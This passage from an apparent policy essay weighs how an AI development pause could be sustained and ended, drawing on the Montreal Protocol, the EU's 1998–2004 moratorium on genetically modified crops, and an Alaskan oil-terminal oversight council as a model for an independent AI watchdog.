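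Treaty partners could be a stronger substitute. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, has lasted for almost 40 years without a mass movement to defend it. Members restricted trade with non-members, rich members paid poorer ones to comply, and manufacturers could sell alternatives. An AI treaty could copy the trade restrictions and payments, but companies might not regard narrower AI systems as an alternative to more powerful ones. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that countries agreed on earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong constituency. They argue that the incentives to continue with AI are much greater. This is true of the financial incentives at least, since nobody had invested hundreds of billions of dollars in human cloning.

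New incidents could also renew support. Existing models would stay on sale during a pause and could still cause harm, and PauseAI's sign-ups doubled after the attack on Hugging Face. But a pause that worked would make the most frightening incidents rarer, and advocates couldn't count on an incident happening around the time a hostile clause appeared.

The argument is strongest for a treaty that several powerful governments want to keep, and weakest for a US statute that passed narrowly. A statute would depend more on organized supporters, at least until the department had finished its rules and survived a change of president.

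### When a campaign should let a pause end

A campaign strong enough to defend a pause might also be able to keep it going too long. In 1998 the European Union stopped approving new genetically modified crops. Several governments said they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labeling the products and tracing them through the food supply. The EU adopted those rules in 2003 and resumed approvals in 2004. Opposition continued, and in 2015 the EU let member states ban cultivation on their own territory, which more than a dozen did. Many opponents had never wanted the crops at all, so meeting the stated conditions did not satisfy them.

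The pause campaign has similar members, including people who dislike chatbots or data centers regardless of the risk of catastrophe. Its staff would also lose their jobs if the pause ended and donors left. PauseAI's leaders say they see the pause as a means of preventing catastrophe and would support a better means if one appeared. As far as anyone can tell they are sincere, but the organization's name would make it hard for them to switch. The Superintelligence Statement does not specify who would decide when there is enough scientific consensus and public support for development to resume.

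The law could set conditions for lifting a pause that an outside body can test, and name that body before the pause begins. The Alaskan council is a useful model for that body. Valdez, whose economy depends on the oil terminal, holds two seats, and the council's mission is to keep the terminal and tankers operating safely, not to stop the oil. Its contract lasts as long as the oil flows. Congress could likewise pay an AI watchdog for as long as companies develop frontier systems, whether or not a pause is in force, so that its staff would have no financial reason to prolong one.
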